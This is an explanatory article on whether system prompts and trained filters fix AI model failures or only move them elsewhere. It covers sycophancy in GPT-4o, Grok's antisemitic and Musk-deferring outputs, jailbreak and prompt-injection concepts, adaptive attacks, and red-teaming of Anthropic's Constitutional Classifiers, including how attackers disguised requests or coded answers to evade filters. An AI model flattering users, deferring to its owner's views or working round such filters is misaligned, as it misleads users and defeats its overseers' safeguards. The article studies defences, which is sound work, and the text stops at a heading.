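# Filters and system prompts versus retraining: do patches fix AI model failures or move them elsewhere?

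## What is a patch outside the model, and what would count as a fix?

A large language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots and coding assistants, produces text according to its weights, the numbers it learned in training. The company that deploys the model usually adds a wrapper of standing instructions, automatic checks on inputs and outputs, and permissions that limit which tools and files the model can reach. When the deployed model fails, for instance by helping someone plan a cyberattack, the developer can change the wrapper or train the model further, which changes its weights. Either change is a patch if the developer makes it to stop a failure it has already found.

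Developers often patch the wrapper around a model, and it is often unclear whether a patch ends a failure or moves it elsewhere. In June 2026, the AI company Anthropic trained a new filter for its model Claude Fable 5. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that the filter blocks a newly reported bypass in over 99% of cases but also flags more harmless coding requests than before. Whether that counts as a fix depends on where the filter sits and what one measures.

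### One request through the system

A user might paste blood test results into a chatbot and ask what the high creatinine reading means. The developer's software starts every conversation with a system prompt, a set of standing instructions such as a rule to recommend a doctor for urgent symptoms. The US standards agency, NIST (2025), notes in its glossary of attacks on AI that a system prompt "may be higher-trust than other forms of input". But the model receives both the instructions and the question as text through the same channel, so a system prompt can influence the answer but cannot guarantee it.

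A filter is a separate check, usually a smaller AI model trained as a classifier, that can block a request or a response. An input filter checks the question. If the question passes, the model starts to write, and an output filter checks the answer as it is written. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) built an output filter that estimates, after every token (a word or piece of a word), how likely the finished answer is to be harmful. Once the estimate crosses a set threshold, the system cuts the answer off. An answer can look innocent on its own, so the filter in *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) checks it together with the question.

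Some filters monitor the model's activations, the intermediate numbers it computes to produce each word. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) describes classifiers that do this as the model writes and can stop an unsafe answer partway. They don't change the model's weights, so they are also part of the wrapper.

When a filter flags a request, the system doesn't have to refuse it. Anthropic's system for Fable 5 instead falls back to a less capable model, which answers the request. At launch this happened in fewer than 5% of sessions on average, according to company figures reported by the trade news site SecurityBrief Asia. The blood-test question could easily have triggered a fallback, because Anthropic released Fable 5 with almost all biology queries blocked. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) lists interpreting lab results among the everyday questions that should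 trigger far fewer fallbacks after an update two months later.

Other checks cover multiple conversations. OpenAI looks for unsafe patterns that no single exchange would reveal, and its *Path to Astra* (2026) describes a stricter limit on what the model will help with for accounts the company rates as higher risk.

### What each repair changes

*SoK* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of attacks on language models and defences against them, sorts the defences by when they act: a filter on the input, the system prompt, fine-tuning, intervention while the model writes, and a filter on the output. Only fine-tuning changes the model itself, because it updates the weights.

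A weight update works through examples and scores. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the usual process. The developer trains the model on ideal responses written by people or other models, then has it answer many prompts, rates the answers, and adjusts the weights to make highly rated answers more likely. No single line in the weights deals with creatinine or cyberattacks. The same weights are used in every conversation, and an adjustment aimed at one behaviour can disturb another. In April 2025 an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, made it noticeably more sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts and fuelled their anger. Each change in the update had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI's early assessment was that the combination may have contributed to the sycophancy.

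A new filter or system prompt doesn't change the model's weights. (Retraining a filter changes only the filter's own weights.) The model behind a new filter can therefore still produce the same answer as before, and the patch works only when the filter detects the request or the answer. A new system prompt changes what the model writes, but only while the prompt stays in place and the model follows it.

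### Why developers start with the wrapper

Companies patch outside the model mainly because it is faster. OpenAI finished releasing the sycophantic GPT-4o update on a Friday, and by Sunday the problem was clear. Late that night the company edited the system prompt to reduce the sycophancy. On Monday it began restoring the previous version of the model, which took around 24 hours even though the company already had the weights. For a new version, OpenAI has to train the model, test its ability and safety, have experts try it, and compare it with the existing one on a small number of users. OpenAI had shipped five major updates to GPT-4o in about a year. Partly because changing the system prompt is faster, the company keeps some policy out of the weights. GPT-5.6 gets its rules on when to ask for a user's confirmation from the system message, and OpenAI lists the ability to update them rapidly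 as a benefit.

Filters take longer to change than instructions. Anthropic took several weeks to narrow its biology filter. It rewrote the rules that define blocked and permitted content, collected comments from experts, made new training data from the rules, retrained the classifier and checked that it still caught dangerous requests. The usual estimate of hours for an outside patch and weeks for retraining a model is therefore more accurate for edited instructions than for retrained filters.

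An outside patch is also easy to undo, because it doesn't change the weights. A developer who deletes a bad instruction gets the old behaviour back at once. Xu and colleagues observe that fine-tuning is expensive up front and developers must repeat it for every model, while many of the alternatives add computation to each request. Although outside patches leave the weights unchanged, they can still have side effects for users, whose harmless requests may be refused.

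Developers sometimes replace a patch outside the model with training. OpenAI had given earlier models extra cautionary instructions to keep them from overwriting users' data, but it trained GPT-5.6 to avoid overwriting data without those instructions. GPT-5.6 scored 0.83 on OpenAI's test of this behavior, slightly below its predecessor's 0.88. Both models scored 0.44 on a measure that also required them to complete the task correctly.

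### Attacks and how researchers count them

Some failures, like the flattery, happen without an attacker, but others are provoked deliberately. A jailbreak is an input by which a user gets a model to do what its safeguards should prevent. In a prompt injection, someone other than the user hides instructions in material the model reads, such as a web page or an email, to make the model act against the user's wishes. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) makes the same distinction, but usage varies: NIST also speaks of "direct" prompt injection when the attacker is the user.

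A universal jailbreak is one technique that works across most harmful requests in an area, such as chemical weapons, though the exact threshold differs between studies. Sharma and colleagues require success on the vast majority of requests, while Cunningham and colleagues, in the follow-up work, refer to a majority. To judge success on a single request, Cunningham and colleagues counted an answer as harmful if it earned at least half the score of an answer from a model without safeguards.

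The attack success rate is the share of attempts, or of test goals, on which an attack gets the forbidden result. Where a filter guards the model, two things have to go wrong together. Wang, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, a survey of such filters, write the condition for an input filter as

Assess(P) = allow and Judge(R, G) = true,

where P is the prompt, R the model's response and G the attacker's harmful goal. The filter lets the prompt through, and a judge finds that the response serves the goal. Take some invented figures: a model gives way to 20 attacks in 100, and its filter misses 10 in 100. If the two kinds of lapse are independent, 2 attacks in 100 succeed. If the filter misses only attacks to which the model also gives way, 10 succeed. This is a live worry, since NIST warns that filters may fail in step with the models they monitor. It also matters which part a test measures.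 OpenAI ran its jailbreak evaluation of GPT-5.6 without the full set of production safeguards, so the scores describe the model and tell us little about the whole product.

A false positive is a harmless request that a safeguard blocks or diverts. Developers partly choose how many false positives to accept. Anthropic sets its filters to trigger on some requests that are probably harmless so that fewer dangerous ones get through. It calls this band of requests the safety margin.

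Attack success rates depend heavily on whether the attacker adapts to the defence. A static test uses a fixed set of attacks that the testers chose without regard to the defence. An adaptive attacker studies the defence and changes the attack in response. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks* measures the difference for several defences on Qwen3-4B, a small open model.

In the 2026 paper, the most successful static attack on each defence worked 21.7% of the time on average, against 41.8% for the most successful adaptive attack, which an automated procedure kept revising in response to the results. Static tests can also rank defences wrongly. *A Layered Input-Output Defense for Open-Weight Language Models under Adaptive Jailbreak Attack* (2026) reports one model on which one defence was stronger against static attacks and another was stronger against adaptive ones. Part of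 the problem, as Nasr and colleagues point out, is that testers reuse prompts that worked against earlier models.

### A test for a fix

A patch is a fix only if the failure rate falls on variants the developer did not use to make the patch, stays low against an adaptive attacker, and does not rise elsewhere.

Unseen variants matter because a developer can nearly always block the example in the bug report. Before releasing its model Astra, OpenAI re-ran the jailbreaks from earlier testing to make sure its safeguards still covered them. This didn't test new attacks, so the company also began another round of red-teaming, meaning authorised attempts to break a system to find its weaknesses.

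It is harder to settle how low an adaptive attacker's success rate must be for a patch to count as a fix. Anthropic considers it probably impossible to make any model impervious to jailbreaks, and aims to make them difficult. Nasr and colleagues assume an attacker with plenty of computing power, and would not call a defence truly secure if a cluster of processors could defeat it in a day. Both positions are reasonable for their purposes, but they can lead to opposite conclusions about the same filter. A success rate therefore means little unless the attacker's access and effort are reported with it.

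As for "elsewhere", a failure can move to:

- other wordings, where a paraphrase, another language or a longer conversation gets the same forbidden result;
- other harms, as when changes to GPT-4o's training brought on flattery;
- other models, whether the fallback model or a competitor's model to which the user turns;
- harmless requests, which the patch now blocks or diverts.

With other wordings the failure rate need not even rise. It is enough that the rate stays high and attackers go there.

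These measurements can differ widely, as in this invented example. A developer learns that a certain wording makes its model fail in 80 of 100 attempts and adds a filter to stop it.

| Invented example | Before the patch | After the patch |
|---|---|---|
| Failures on the original wording | 80 in 100 | 1 in 100 |
| Failures on rewordings | 80 in 100 | 60 in 100 |
| Harmless requests blocked | 2 in 1,000 | 30 in 1,000 |

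The failure rate drops by 79 points on the original wording and by 20 points on rewordings the developer had not seen, so about a quarter of the gain carries over. The benefit is smaller still against an attacker who can retry. If each rewording is an independent attempt, an attacker with three tries succeeds with probability 1 − 0.2³, about 99%, before the patch and 1 − 0.4³, about 94%, after it. The filter also blocks 28 more harmless requests in every 1,000.

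A developer who tested only the original wording would have seen failures fall from 80 to 1, concluded that the patch had removed almost 99% of the problem, and released it. The developer would have learned about the rewordings and the extra refusals later, from attackers and annoyed customers.

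## Can a new system prompt correct a model's behaviour?

A new system prompt is quick to deploy, but it only adds text to the model's input. The model's weights determine whether it follows that text and gives it priority over the rest of the conversation, so the patch relies on the same training that may have produced the failure.

### How a model learns to put the system prompt first

A deployed model takes instructions from several parties. *Training LLMs to Enforce Multi-Level Instruction Hierarchies via Gravity-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) lists a platform provider that sets safety policies, an application developer who writes the system prompt, and a user who types a question. Suppose a bank's system prompt restricts its chatbot to banking, and a customer asks for a poem. Markers show the model where the bank's text ends and the customer's begins, but they don't force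 it to follow the bank's instructions. The model has to learn that the bank's text outranks the customer's.

Researchers call this ranking an instruction hierarchy. When two instructions conflict, the model should follow the one from the higher-ranked source. *IH-Benchmark* (2026) distinguishes this skill from ordinary instruction following, or doing what a given instruction asks. A model can be excellent at writing poems on request and still wrongly write one for the bank's customer.

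Developers teach a model which instructions take priority by training it on examples in which instructions conflict. Wallace and colleagues proposed the first such training method in 2024 and used it on GPT-3.5 with three levels of instruction. Each extra level gives the model more to learn, because it has to rank every pair of levels correctly, and five levels form ten pairs. *Reasoning Up the Instruction Ladder for Controllable Language Models* (2025) describes a version with only two levels, system and user. An AI model rewrote half of the user prompts so that they conflicted with the system prompt. The model in training was supposed to follow the system prompt, reject the conflicting part of the request and help with the rest. To earn its reward, it had to work out how the two prompts related. After this training, developers could steer the model by adding rules to the system prompt.

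Models still rank conflicting instructions wrongly, often putting the user's above the system prompt's. *IF-RewardBench* (2026) tested AI models as judges that pick the better of two answers. When the system prompt and the user disagreed, the judges tended to pick the answer that obeyed the user. On examples built from an older collection of such conflicts, most judges did significantly worse than random guessing. *Steering Instruction Hierarchies at Inference Time* (2026) points out that a strong system prompt should in theory stop many attacks by itself, but a model can internally give the user's request more weight.

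The same system prompt may also work less well on a new version of a model, because the new version can be worse at following it. OpenAI trains its models to rank system messages above developer messages, and developer messages above user messages. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) describes two tests of this ranking, in which a user tries to extract a secret from the system prompt or to make the model say a phrase that the system message forbids unless a secret condition is met. OpenAI reported regressions for gpt-5-main, the successor to GPT-4o, and promised a fix.

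### GPT-4o's flattery

A new system prompt is most likely to correct a model's behaviour when no attacker is trying to make the model disregard it. The flattery that followed the GPT-4o update of April 2025, for example, involved no attacker.

The cause lay in training. The update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which are sometimes higher for agreeable answers. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Its release process had no test for sycophancy. The results of other tests looked good, and the small group of users who tried the model seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway.

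OpenAI changed GPT-4o's system prompt as a temporary workaround while it restored the earlier model. Aidan McLaughlin of OpenAI had at first announced that the company launched the model with a system message that had unintended effects, and that it had now found an antidote. *A comparison of ChatGPT/GPT-4o's previous and current system prompts* (Willison, 2025) shows that the old prompt asked the model to "match the user's vibe", while the new one asked it to be direct and avoid "ungrounded or sycophantic flattery". OpenAI later confirmed that the "vibe" phrase wasn't the cause, and other observers reported that it had been in the prompt for much longer.

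OpenAI wrote that the edit was meant to "mitigate much of the negative impact quickly", but didn't say how much it helped. The company clearly didn't consider the edit enough, since it began the rollback the next day. In its first statement on the episode, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, it promised to refine both its training techniques and system prompts.

OpenAI later said that prompts have "a more limited impact on model outputs" than changes in training. For GPT-5, it scored the model's answers for sycophancy and used the score as a reward in training. On a fixed set of test messages, gpt-5-main scored 0.052, against 0.145 for the most recent GPT-4o (lower is better). In early tests with real users, sycophantic answers were 69% less common for free users and 75% less common for paying users. These results don't cleanly compare training with prompting, because GPT-5 differed from GPT-4o in many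 other ways. Scoring the flattering model with and without its new prompt would have been a cleaner test, but OpenAI's accounts don't include those scores.

The episode also shows that a written rule can do little by itself. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, pointed out to Fortune (2025) that the company's published specification for its models already had an entire section against sycophancy. OpenAI then trained a sycophantic model anyway.

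### Grok's system prompt as cause and repair

Grok, a chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, replies to posts on the social network X. xAI said the system prompt caused Grok's failures in May and July 2025.

Early on 14 May, someone made an unauthorised change to Grok's prompt that "directed Grok to provide a specific response on a political topic", according to a company statement printed by VentureBeat. Grok began to bring up an alleged "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to unrelated questions. The Decoder's *xAI reverses Grok's prompt changes after racist responses* (2025) reports that one user had asked about a picture of a dog and another about a baseball player's performance. When users complained, Grok apologised and then brought up the subject again. xAI restored the previous prompt and promised to publish its prompts, make reviews stricter and add round-the-clock monitoring.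 A week after the change, Grok was answering questions about South Africa using mainstream academic sources.

If bad text in the prompt causes a failure, removing that text fixes the cause. It's harder to tell what else the text caused. On 15 May Grok also cast doubt on the number of Jews killed in the Holocaust. The Decoder suggests this may have been a side effect, because the altered prompt reportedly told Grok to be sceptical of mainstream narratives. xAI did not clarify whether the two were connected. Not every change in Grok's answers comes from its prompt, either. Earlier in 2025, xAI had removed instructions that shielded Musk and Donald Trump from being named as sources of misinformation, yet Grok's answers on the subject stayed milder than before. The Decoder suspects xAI was also using other controls, such as fine-tuning.

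The July failure was worse. On the night of 7 July, an update restored outdated instructions to Grok's prompt for 16 hours, according to the company timeline in Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025). Grok praised Hitler, posted antisemitic remarks and called itself "MechaHitler". xAI then removed parts of the prompt to see which ones mattered, and blamed three lines, which Willison reproduces. xAI had told Grok in one line that it was not afraid to offend politically correct people, in another to reflect the tone of the post it was answering, and in the third to reply like a human and keep the exchange engaging. By xAI's account, these lines led Grok to ignore its core values for the sake of engagement and to reinforce any hate speech already in the thread.

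None of these lines mentions Jews or Hitler, so a reviewer looking for offensive content could easily have passed them. The software developer Ian Bicking, whom Willison quotes, thought it credulous to blame the prompt at all. He argued that a small prompt change can't push other companies' models into Nazism, and took the episode as a sign of looser safety work at xAI. Patrick Hall, who teaches data ethics at George Washington University, told NPR in *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025) that language models don't "precisely understand their system prompts" and that their early training uses unfiltered text from the internet.

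xAI's official explanation blamed the prompt and not the model, but Musk's own remarks were closer to Bicking's view. On 9 July Musk wrote that Grok had been "too compliant to user prompts", which would be a fault in the learned ranking of instructions. Three days later Musk reported having spent several hours trying to solve the problem with the system prompt. The obstacle was "too much garbage coming in at the foundation model level", according to the post as quoted by Maginative (2025), and Musk expected the next foundation model to be much better.

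These explanations are compatible. The ablations are evidence that the three lines set off the behaviour, and the weights must have made it possible. Deleting the lines stops the outburst but leaves a model that another careless line could set off. xAI's new prompt wasn't especially cautious. It still encouraged politically incorrect claims if empirical evidence supported them, according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI company xAI apologizes "deeply" for Grok's "horrific behavior"*.

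Grok 4, a new model that xAI released the same week, had a different fault. When users asked about contested subjects such as abortion or the Israeli-Palestinian conflict, it often searched X for Musk's opinions first, although nothing in its prompt told it to. According to xAI, the model reasoned that an AI has no opinions of its own and looked for those of its maker. When users asked for its surname, it searched the web and found the "MechaHitler" meme that had come out of the earlier failure.

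xAI patched both problems in the prompt. One new line required answers to come from independent analysis and not from the stated beliefs of Musk, xAI or past versions of Grok. Another told the model not to trust outside sources about its own identity and to avoid searching in such cases, to which xAI later added "even when asked". The company did not present the prompt as the final repair. A comment in the prompt, quoted in The Decoder's *xAI says Grok 4 is no longer searching for Musk's views* (2025), promised that "a fix to the underlying model is in the works".

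### Two repairs from 2026

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) documents one prompt repair unusually well. It explains why the company's models kept mentioning goblins and gremlins. After the launch of GPT-5.1, use of the word "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175%. OpenAI traced the habit to a training reward for an optional "Nerdy" personality, which had its own system prompt. In 76.2% of the datasets OpenAI audited, this reward favoured answers containing "goblin" or "gremlin" over other answers to the same problem. The Nerdy personality accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its goblin mentions.

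OpenAI had applied the reward only when the Nerdy prompt was present. But as mentions of the creatures increased under that prompt, they increased by nearly the same proportion without it. Some of the model's own answers then went into later training data and reinforced the habit. A behaviour that a model learns under one system prompt can therefore appear under others.

In March 2026 OpenAI withdrew the Nerdy personality, and mentions of goblins fell in GPT-5.4 Thinking. It also removed the reward and filtered creature words out of its training data. These changes came too late for GPT-5.5, which was already in training. When employees noticed goblins in Codex, the company's coding agent, OpenAI added an instruction against them. The instruction also bans raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons, according to Gizmodo's *‘Never Talk About Goblins’*. OpenAI also published a command that lets users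 start Codex without the instruction. The instruction is a sensible patch for a verbal tic, but it suppresses the habit only in Codex and leaves it in the model's weights.

In the same spring, Anthropic changed a system prompt to fix one problem and caused another. Claude Opus 4.7 tended to write at length, so the prompt for Anthropic's coding product, Claude Code, told the model to keep text between tool calls to 25 words and final answers to 100, unless the task needed more. Anthropic released the instruction on 16 April, after several weeks of testing had shown no harm. Users were meanwhile complaining that Claude Code had become worse. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* attributes the complaints to three changes, including the word limits. When the company removed lines from the prompt one by one and ran a broader set of tests, one test showed a 3% drop for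 both Opus 4.7 and its predecessor. Anthropic withdrew the instruction on 20 April.

A 3% drop on one test is small, but the word limit could plausibly have caused it. Anthropic says that the model's wordiness makes it smarter on hard problems, so limiting its words could also limit the quality of its work. The patch addressed the length of the answers but made the code somewhat worse. Anthropic now runs a broad set of tests on each model for every change to Claude Code's system prompt. For changes that might reduce intelligence, it has added a waiting period and a gradual release. These checks are worth having, but they slow down prompt edits, which are attractive because they are fast.

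### Safety instructions on a fixed model

The cases above are single episodes, and none of the companies published a measurement of how well its prompt edit corrected the original failure. Abdulkadir (2025), in *Auto-Tuning Safety Guardrails for Black-Box Large Language Models*, tried to measure the effect of safety instructions directly. The study kept the weights of a small open model, Mistral-7B-Instruct, fixed and varied only the safety instructions and a filter on its answers. Four instructions, two about jailbreaks and two about malware, could each be on or off. The filter could be off, or could replace an answer with a stock refusal when a classifier put the probability of harm at or above a threshold of either 0.5 or 0.8. Abdulkadir tested each of the 48 combinations (2⁴ × 3) on 50 requests for malware, 50 well-known jailbreaks and 50 harmless requests.

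| Configuration | Attack success, malware | Attack success, jailbreaks | Harmless requests with a flagged answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| No safety instructions, no filter | 0.48 | 0.98 | 0.42 |
| Both malware instructions | 0.48 | 0.98 | 0.44 |
| All four instructions | 0.50 | 0.96 | 0.32 |
| Filter only, threshold 0.5 | 0.44 | 0.90 | 0.22 |
| Filter only, threshold 0.8 | 0.38 | 0.90 | 0.32 |
| All four instructions, filter at 0.5 | 0.40 | 0.90 | 0.22 |

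The instructions alone had almost no measurable effect on attacks. Of the 15 combinations without a filter, eight had a higher malware rate than the bare model, two had the same rate and five had a lower one. The jailbreak rate stayed between 0.96 and 1.00 without a filter, and fell only to between 0.88 and 0.94 with one.

The study is too small to support much more. With 50 requests, a measured rate of 0.48 has a 95% margin of error of about 0.14, and every malware result without a filter falls within that margin. The filter's best malware result, 0.38, is five fewer successes than the bare model had, and it probably came from the more permissive threshold by chance. The evidence is also weak for Abdulkadir's conclusion that prompts combined with filtering treat harmless requests better than filtering alone. The filter at 0.5 reached 0.22 without any instructions, and the best combination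 reached 0.16, which is better by three requests.

A more serious problem is that the same classifier both filtered the answers and decided which attacks had succeeded, a bias that Abdulkadir acknowledges. At the lower threshold, the filter had already replaced every answer that the classifier scored at 0.5 or above. If the cutoff for a successful attack was also 0.5, all the remaining "successes" at that setting were stock refusals that the classifier scored as harmful, presumably because it scored them together with the attack. It may have misclassified the model's own refusals in the same way, in which case the instructions could have worked better than the table suggests.

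The study does offer a quick way to tune a wrapper. An automatic search tried 24 configurations on 10 requests of each kind, then retested the best five in full. It found settings about as good as those found by testing the complete set of 48, in roughly an eighth of the time. But the search optimises whatever the judge measures, so a faulty judge would lead it to the wrong settings.

### Which failures a prompt can correct

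One way to tell whether an instruction has corrected a behaviour or only suppressed it is to remove the instruction. Grok's fixation on South Africa came with a change to its prompt, so once the old text was restored, no further instruction was needed to suppress it. GPT-5.5's tendency to mention goblins, however, returns when a Codex user deletes the instruction against it.

System prompts work best for behaviour that a developer can describe in a sentence and that the model can already produce on request, such as using a cooler tone, giving shorter answers or avoiding a specific topic. For these failures, leaving the weights unchanged may not matter, as long as every product built on the model includes the instruction and someone checks what else it affects.

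A tendency that takes many forms is harder to describe in a prompt. OpenAI's emergency prompt warned GPT-4o against flattery, but the faulty update had also made the model do other things, such as urge users to act on impulse. The prompt could correct those only if the model generalised from "flattery" to the rest. Grok's deference to Musk may be another example. Months after xAI told the model not to adopt Musk's opinions, eWeek's *Elon Musk Tops Every Grok Matchup, No Matter the Prompt* reported that Grok kept ranking Musk first in comparisons, with a new justification each time the premise changed. Nobody has shown that adopting his opinions and ranking him first share a cause, but an instruction about the former would not obviously cover the latter.

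Deliberate misuse is even harder to prevent with a system prompt, because the attacker is trying to make the model prioritize other instructions over it. A filter can block an answer even if the model ignores the system prompt.

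## How well do trained filters block misuse?

A trained filter learns from examples which requests and answers to block. The best-documented are Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers, which screen for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Anthropic researchers described the first version in January 2025 and a much cheaper one in January 2026. Most of the published results come from Anthropic, but it paid outsiders to carry out much of the attack testing.

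### From written rules to a working filter

The developers begin with a constitution, a list of rules in ordinary language that sorts content into permitted and forbidden categories. Anthropic gives the example of allowing recipes for mustard but not for mustard gas. For chemical weapons, the rules permit content such as explanations of high-school chemistry and forbid content such as methods for purifying restricted chemicals.

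Sharma and colleagues then used a language model without safety training to turn the rules into training examples. It wrote requests in every category, along with harmful and harmless answers. They made more examples by translating these, paraphrasing them and rewriting them in the style of known jailbreaks. They also had a model invent new attacks from descriptions of old ones, and added ordinary requests from contractors. The harmless examples teach the filter not to block every question that mentions a chemical.

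The filters are themselves language models, which the researchers trained further to act as classifiers. The input filter checks the whole prompt. Besides harmful requests, it blocks attempts to agree on a code with the model, because the output filter might miss a coded answer. The output filter has to judge an answer while the model is still writing it, although each training example has a label only for the finished answer. The researchers therefore trained it to predict the final label from every partial answer, by minimising

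loss = λ · L_text + L_label(y, p₁) + L_label(y, p₂) + … + L_label(y, p_T).

Here y is 1 if the finished answer is harmful and 0 if it is harmless, and pₖ is the filter's estimate, after k of the T tokens, of the probability that the finished answer is harmful. L_label is −log pₖ for a harmful answer and −log(1 − pₖ) for a harmless one. For a harmful answer, L_label is therefore about 0.1 when pₖ is 0.9 and about 2.3 when pₖ is 0.1. L_text measures how well the filter still predicts text, and λ sets its weight.

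In use, the filter permanently stops an answer as soon as one estimate exceeds the threshold. During training, the researchers therefore gradually replaced each estimate pₖ with the highest one up to that point. They then chose the thresholds that caught the most jailbreaks while keeping refusals within fixed limits. For example, the filters could raise the refusal rate by at most half a percentage point on multi-turn exchanges from a public collection of chatbot conversations.

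A developer can repeat these steps with revised rules. Anthropic did this for Fable 5's biology filter in August 2026, and biology fallbacks fell by about 85% in its tests.

### The first system under attack

The 2025 results come from two versions of the filters. Red-teamers spent thousands of hours attacking a prototype that refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chatbot site. Sharma and colleagues also report a low refusal rate and modest extra computation for a later version, which they tested only with automated methods.

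To test the prototype, Anthropic offered up to $15,000 for a jailbreak that made Claude 3.5 Sonnet answer ten forbidden questions, and told participants how the system was built. The 183 active participants spent an estimated 4,720 hours on the task (90% confidence interval 3,242 to 7,417). None of their 113 reports showed the model answering all ten questions with even half the detail that a model without safeguards gives. Nine showed it answering more than six questions at that level, and none showed it answering more than five in full detail.

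Many of the best reports scored well because of weaknesses in the grading. Some participants made their questions so innocent that the answers were probably of little use, and others got very long answers that earned points through length alone. The scores may therefore understate how well the prototype worked. But a filter that refuses nearly half of all traffic ought to stop most attacks.

The researchers also replayed a random sample of the attackers' prompts against different versions of the system. About 16% succeeded against a model without safety training, and about 14% against one with it. An input filter cut the rate to 2%, and both filters together cut it to 0.5%. The researchers think the 16% figure is so low because attackers had changed the meaning of the questions to get around the safeguards. The results may overstate the filters' advantage over safety training, since anyone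 attacking a guarded model also has to write prompts that get past its training.

The later version used smaller, cheaper filters and covered only chemical weapons. On automatically generated jailbreaks that used techniques left out of the training data, the success rate fell from 86% to 4.4%. The filters raised computing costs by 23.7%. In a sample of 5,000 conversations, refusals rose by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 conversations. Anthropic acknowledges that this increase was not statistically significant.

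Users with chemistry questions saw a larger increase in refusals. When the researchers applied the improved method to the prototype's broader rules, it wrongly refused about 1.74% of traffic. The 0.38-point figure therefore describes one narrow filter, and a filter that covers more subjects will probably refuse more harmless requests.

For a week in February 2025, Anthropic let the public try to make a model protected by filters answer eight questions about chemical weapons. The 339 people who got past at least one question spent about 3,700 hours on the challenge. Nobody got past all eight in the first five days, but four participants did in the last two, one with a jailbreak that Anthropic judged universal and another with one it considered borderline. An automatic grader told participants whether each answer was detailed enough, and Anthropic left the filters unchanged all week. A criminal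 would have neither advantage, but could keep trying for longer than a week.

### Checking the answer together with the question

Further testing exposed a weakness in having the input filter check only the prompt and the output filter check only the answer. Attackers could hide a request among harmless material, or get an answer that looked innocent without the question.

Such disguises often make the model's answers worse. Cunningham and colleagues had Claude Opus 4 take a test of difficult science questions under the constraints of two attacks. Its accuracy fell from 74.2% to 49% under one attack and to 32.3% under the other. The old filters therefore hindered even attackers who got past them. But the drop differed a lot between the two attacks, so attackers could probably find a disguise that reduces accuracy less.

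The researchers replaced both filters with one "exchange classifier", which checks the prompt and then keeps checking the prompt and answer together as the answer is written. They used the kind of filter they had used for inputs and gave it the answer too, without training it specially for this, so any improvement came mainly from showing the filter more of the conversation.

Red-teamers found 13 high-risk jailbreaks in 695,000 queries against the separate filters and two in 226,000 against the exchange classifier. A jailbreak counted as high-risk if it got answers to more than five of eight target questions, with at least half the detail an unguarded model gave. The rate fell by about half, but the numbers are small. At the separate filters' rate, 226,000 queries would produce about four high-risk jailbreaks, and the chance of seeing two or fewer would be roughly one in five. The exchange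 classifier also cost 50% more to run, because a larger model checked the answers.

### Cascades and probes

A cascade reduces computation by using a small filter to decide which exchanges a larger one should check. In the first cascade that Cunningham and colleagues built, a small model checked every exchange and passed about 10% of traffic to a larger model. The small model could not refuse anything, so its false alarms used extra computation but didn't annoy users, and the researchers could make it very sensitive. Together with newer models and other efficiency improvements, this design reduced the exchange classifier's computation by a factor of 5.4. However, the larger filter in a cascade never checks an attack that the first one misses.

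The final system uses a linear probe as its first stage. For every token, the guarded model computes thousands of activations, which it would otherwise discard after use. The probe multiplies each activation by a learned number, adds up the results and converts the sum into a probability:

p = σ(W · a + b),

where a is the list of activations, W and b are the numbers the probe has learned, and σ is a function that maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Cunningham and colleagues calculate that a probe on a mid-sized open model, Gemma 3 27B, needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token. A small separate filter with 4 billion weights needs about 8 billion, or roughly 21,000 times as many.

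A probe this simple can easily raise false alarms, so the researchers changed how they trained it. They averaged its scores over 16 tokens, so that one odd word would not trigger it. They also dealt with a problem in the labels. Two conversations can begin with the same harmless sentences and then diverge, with only one turning harmful. Ordinary training would push the probe towards a probability of 50% throughout the shared opening. The researchers instead weighted the error at each token t by

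w_t = exp(z_t/τ) / Σ exp(z_s/τ),

where z_t is the averaged score before its conversion to a probability, τ controls how sharply the weights differ, and the sum runs over all scored tokens s. Tokens with low scores get almost no weight, so the probe can treat the opening as harmless without penalty. A confident false alarm in a harmless conversation gets a high weight and a large penalty.

On about 7,000 exchanges from earlier red-teaming, the probe let through about 1.4% of attacks, almost matching a separate filter built from the model Claude Haiku 4.5. The two worked better together than either did alone, because their mistakes overlapped less than those of two separate filters. The final system therefore combines them. When the probe's score crosses a threshold, the separate filter checks the exchange, and the system computes a final score:

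z_final = 0.55 · z_probe + 0.45 · z_filter.

The researchers ran this system on real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 in December 2025 to measure what it would flag. The probe escalated about 5.5% of traffic, and the full system flagged 0.05% for refusal.

| System | Computing cost (separate filters = 100) | High-risk jailbreaks found | Real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output filters | 100 | 13 in 695,000 queries | 0.073% |
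| Exchange classifier | 150 | 2 in 226,000 queries | 0.038% |
| Two-stage cascade | 27.8 | 5 in 569,000 queries | 0.036% |
| Final system with probe | 3.5 | 1 in 198,000 queries | 0.050% |

The advertised 40-fold reduction in computation is relative to the exchange classifier, the design that uses the most. The final system uses about 29 times less computation than separate filters. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that the system adds roughly 1% to the computation used by the guarded model.

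The final system refused 0.05% of traffic, only about a third less than the 0.073% refused by the researchers' newer build of the separate filters. The 87% drop that Anthropic advertises is measured from the 0.38% in the 2025 paper. The final system also refused slightly more than the cascade without a probe. Robustness seems to have improved, since the three newer systems together had eight high-risk jailbreaks in 993,000 queries, less than half the old rate. This comparison is not exact, because the researchers changed some of the questions and rewards between campaigns.

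### What "no universal jailbreak" meant

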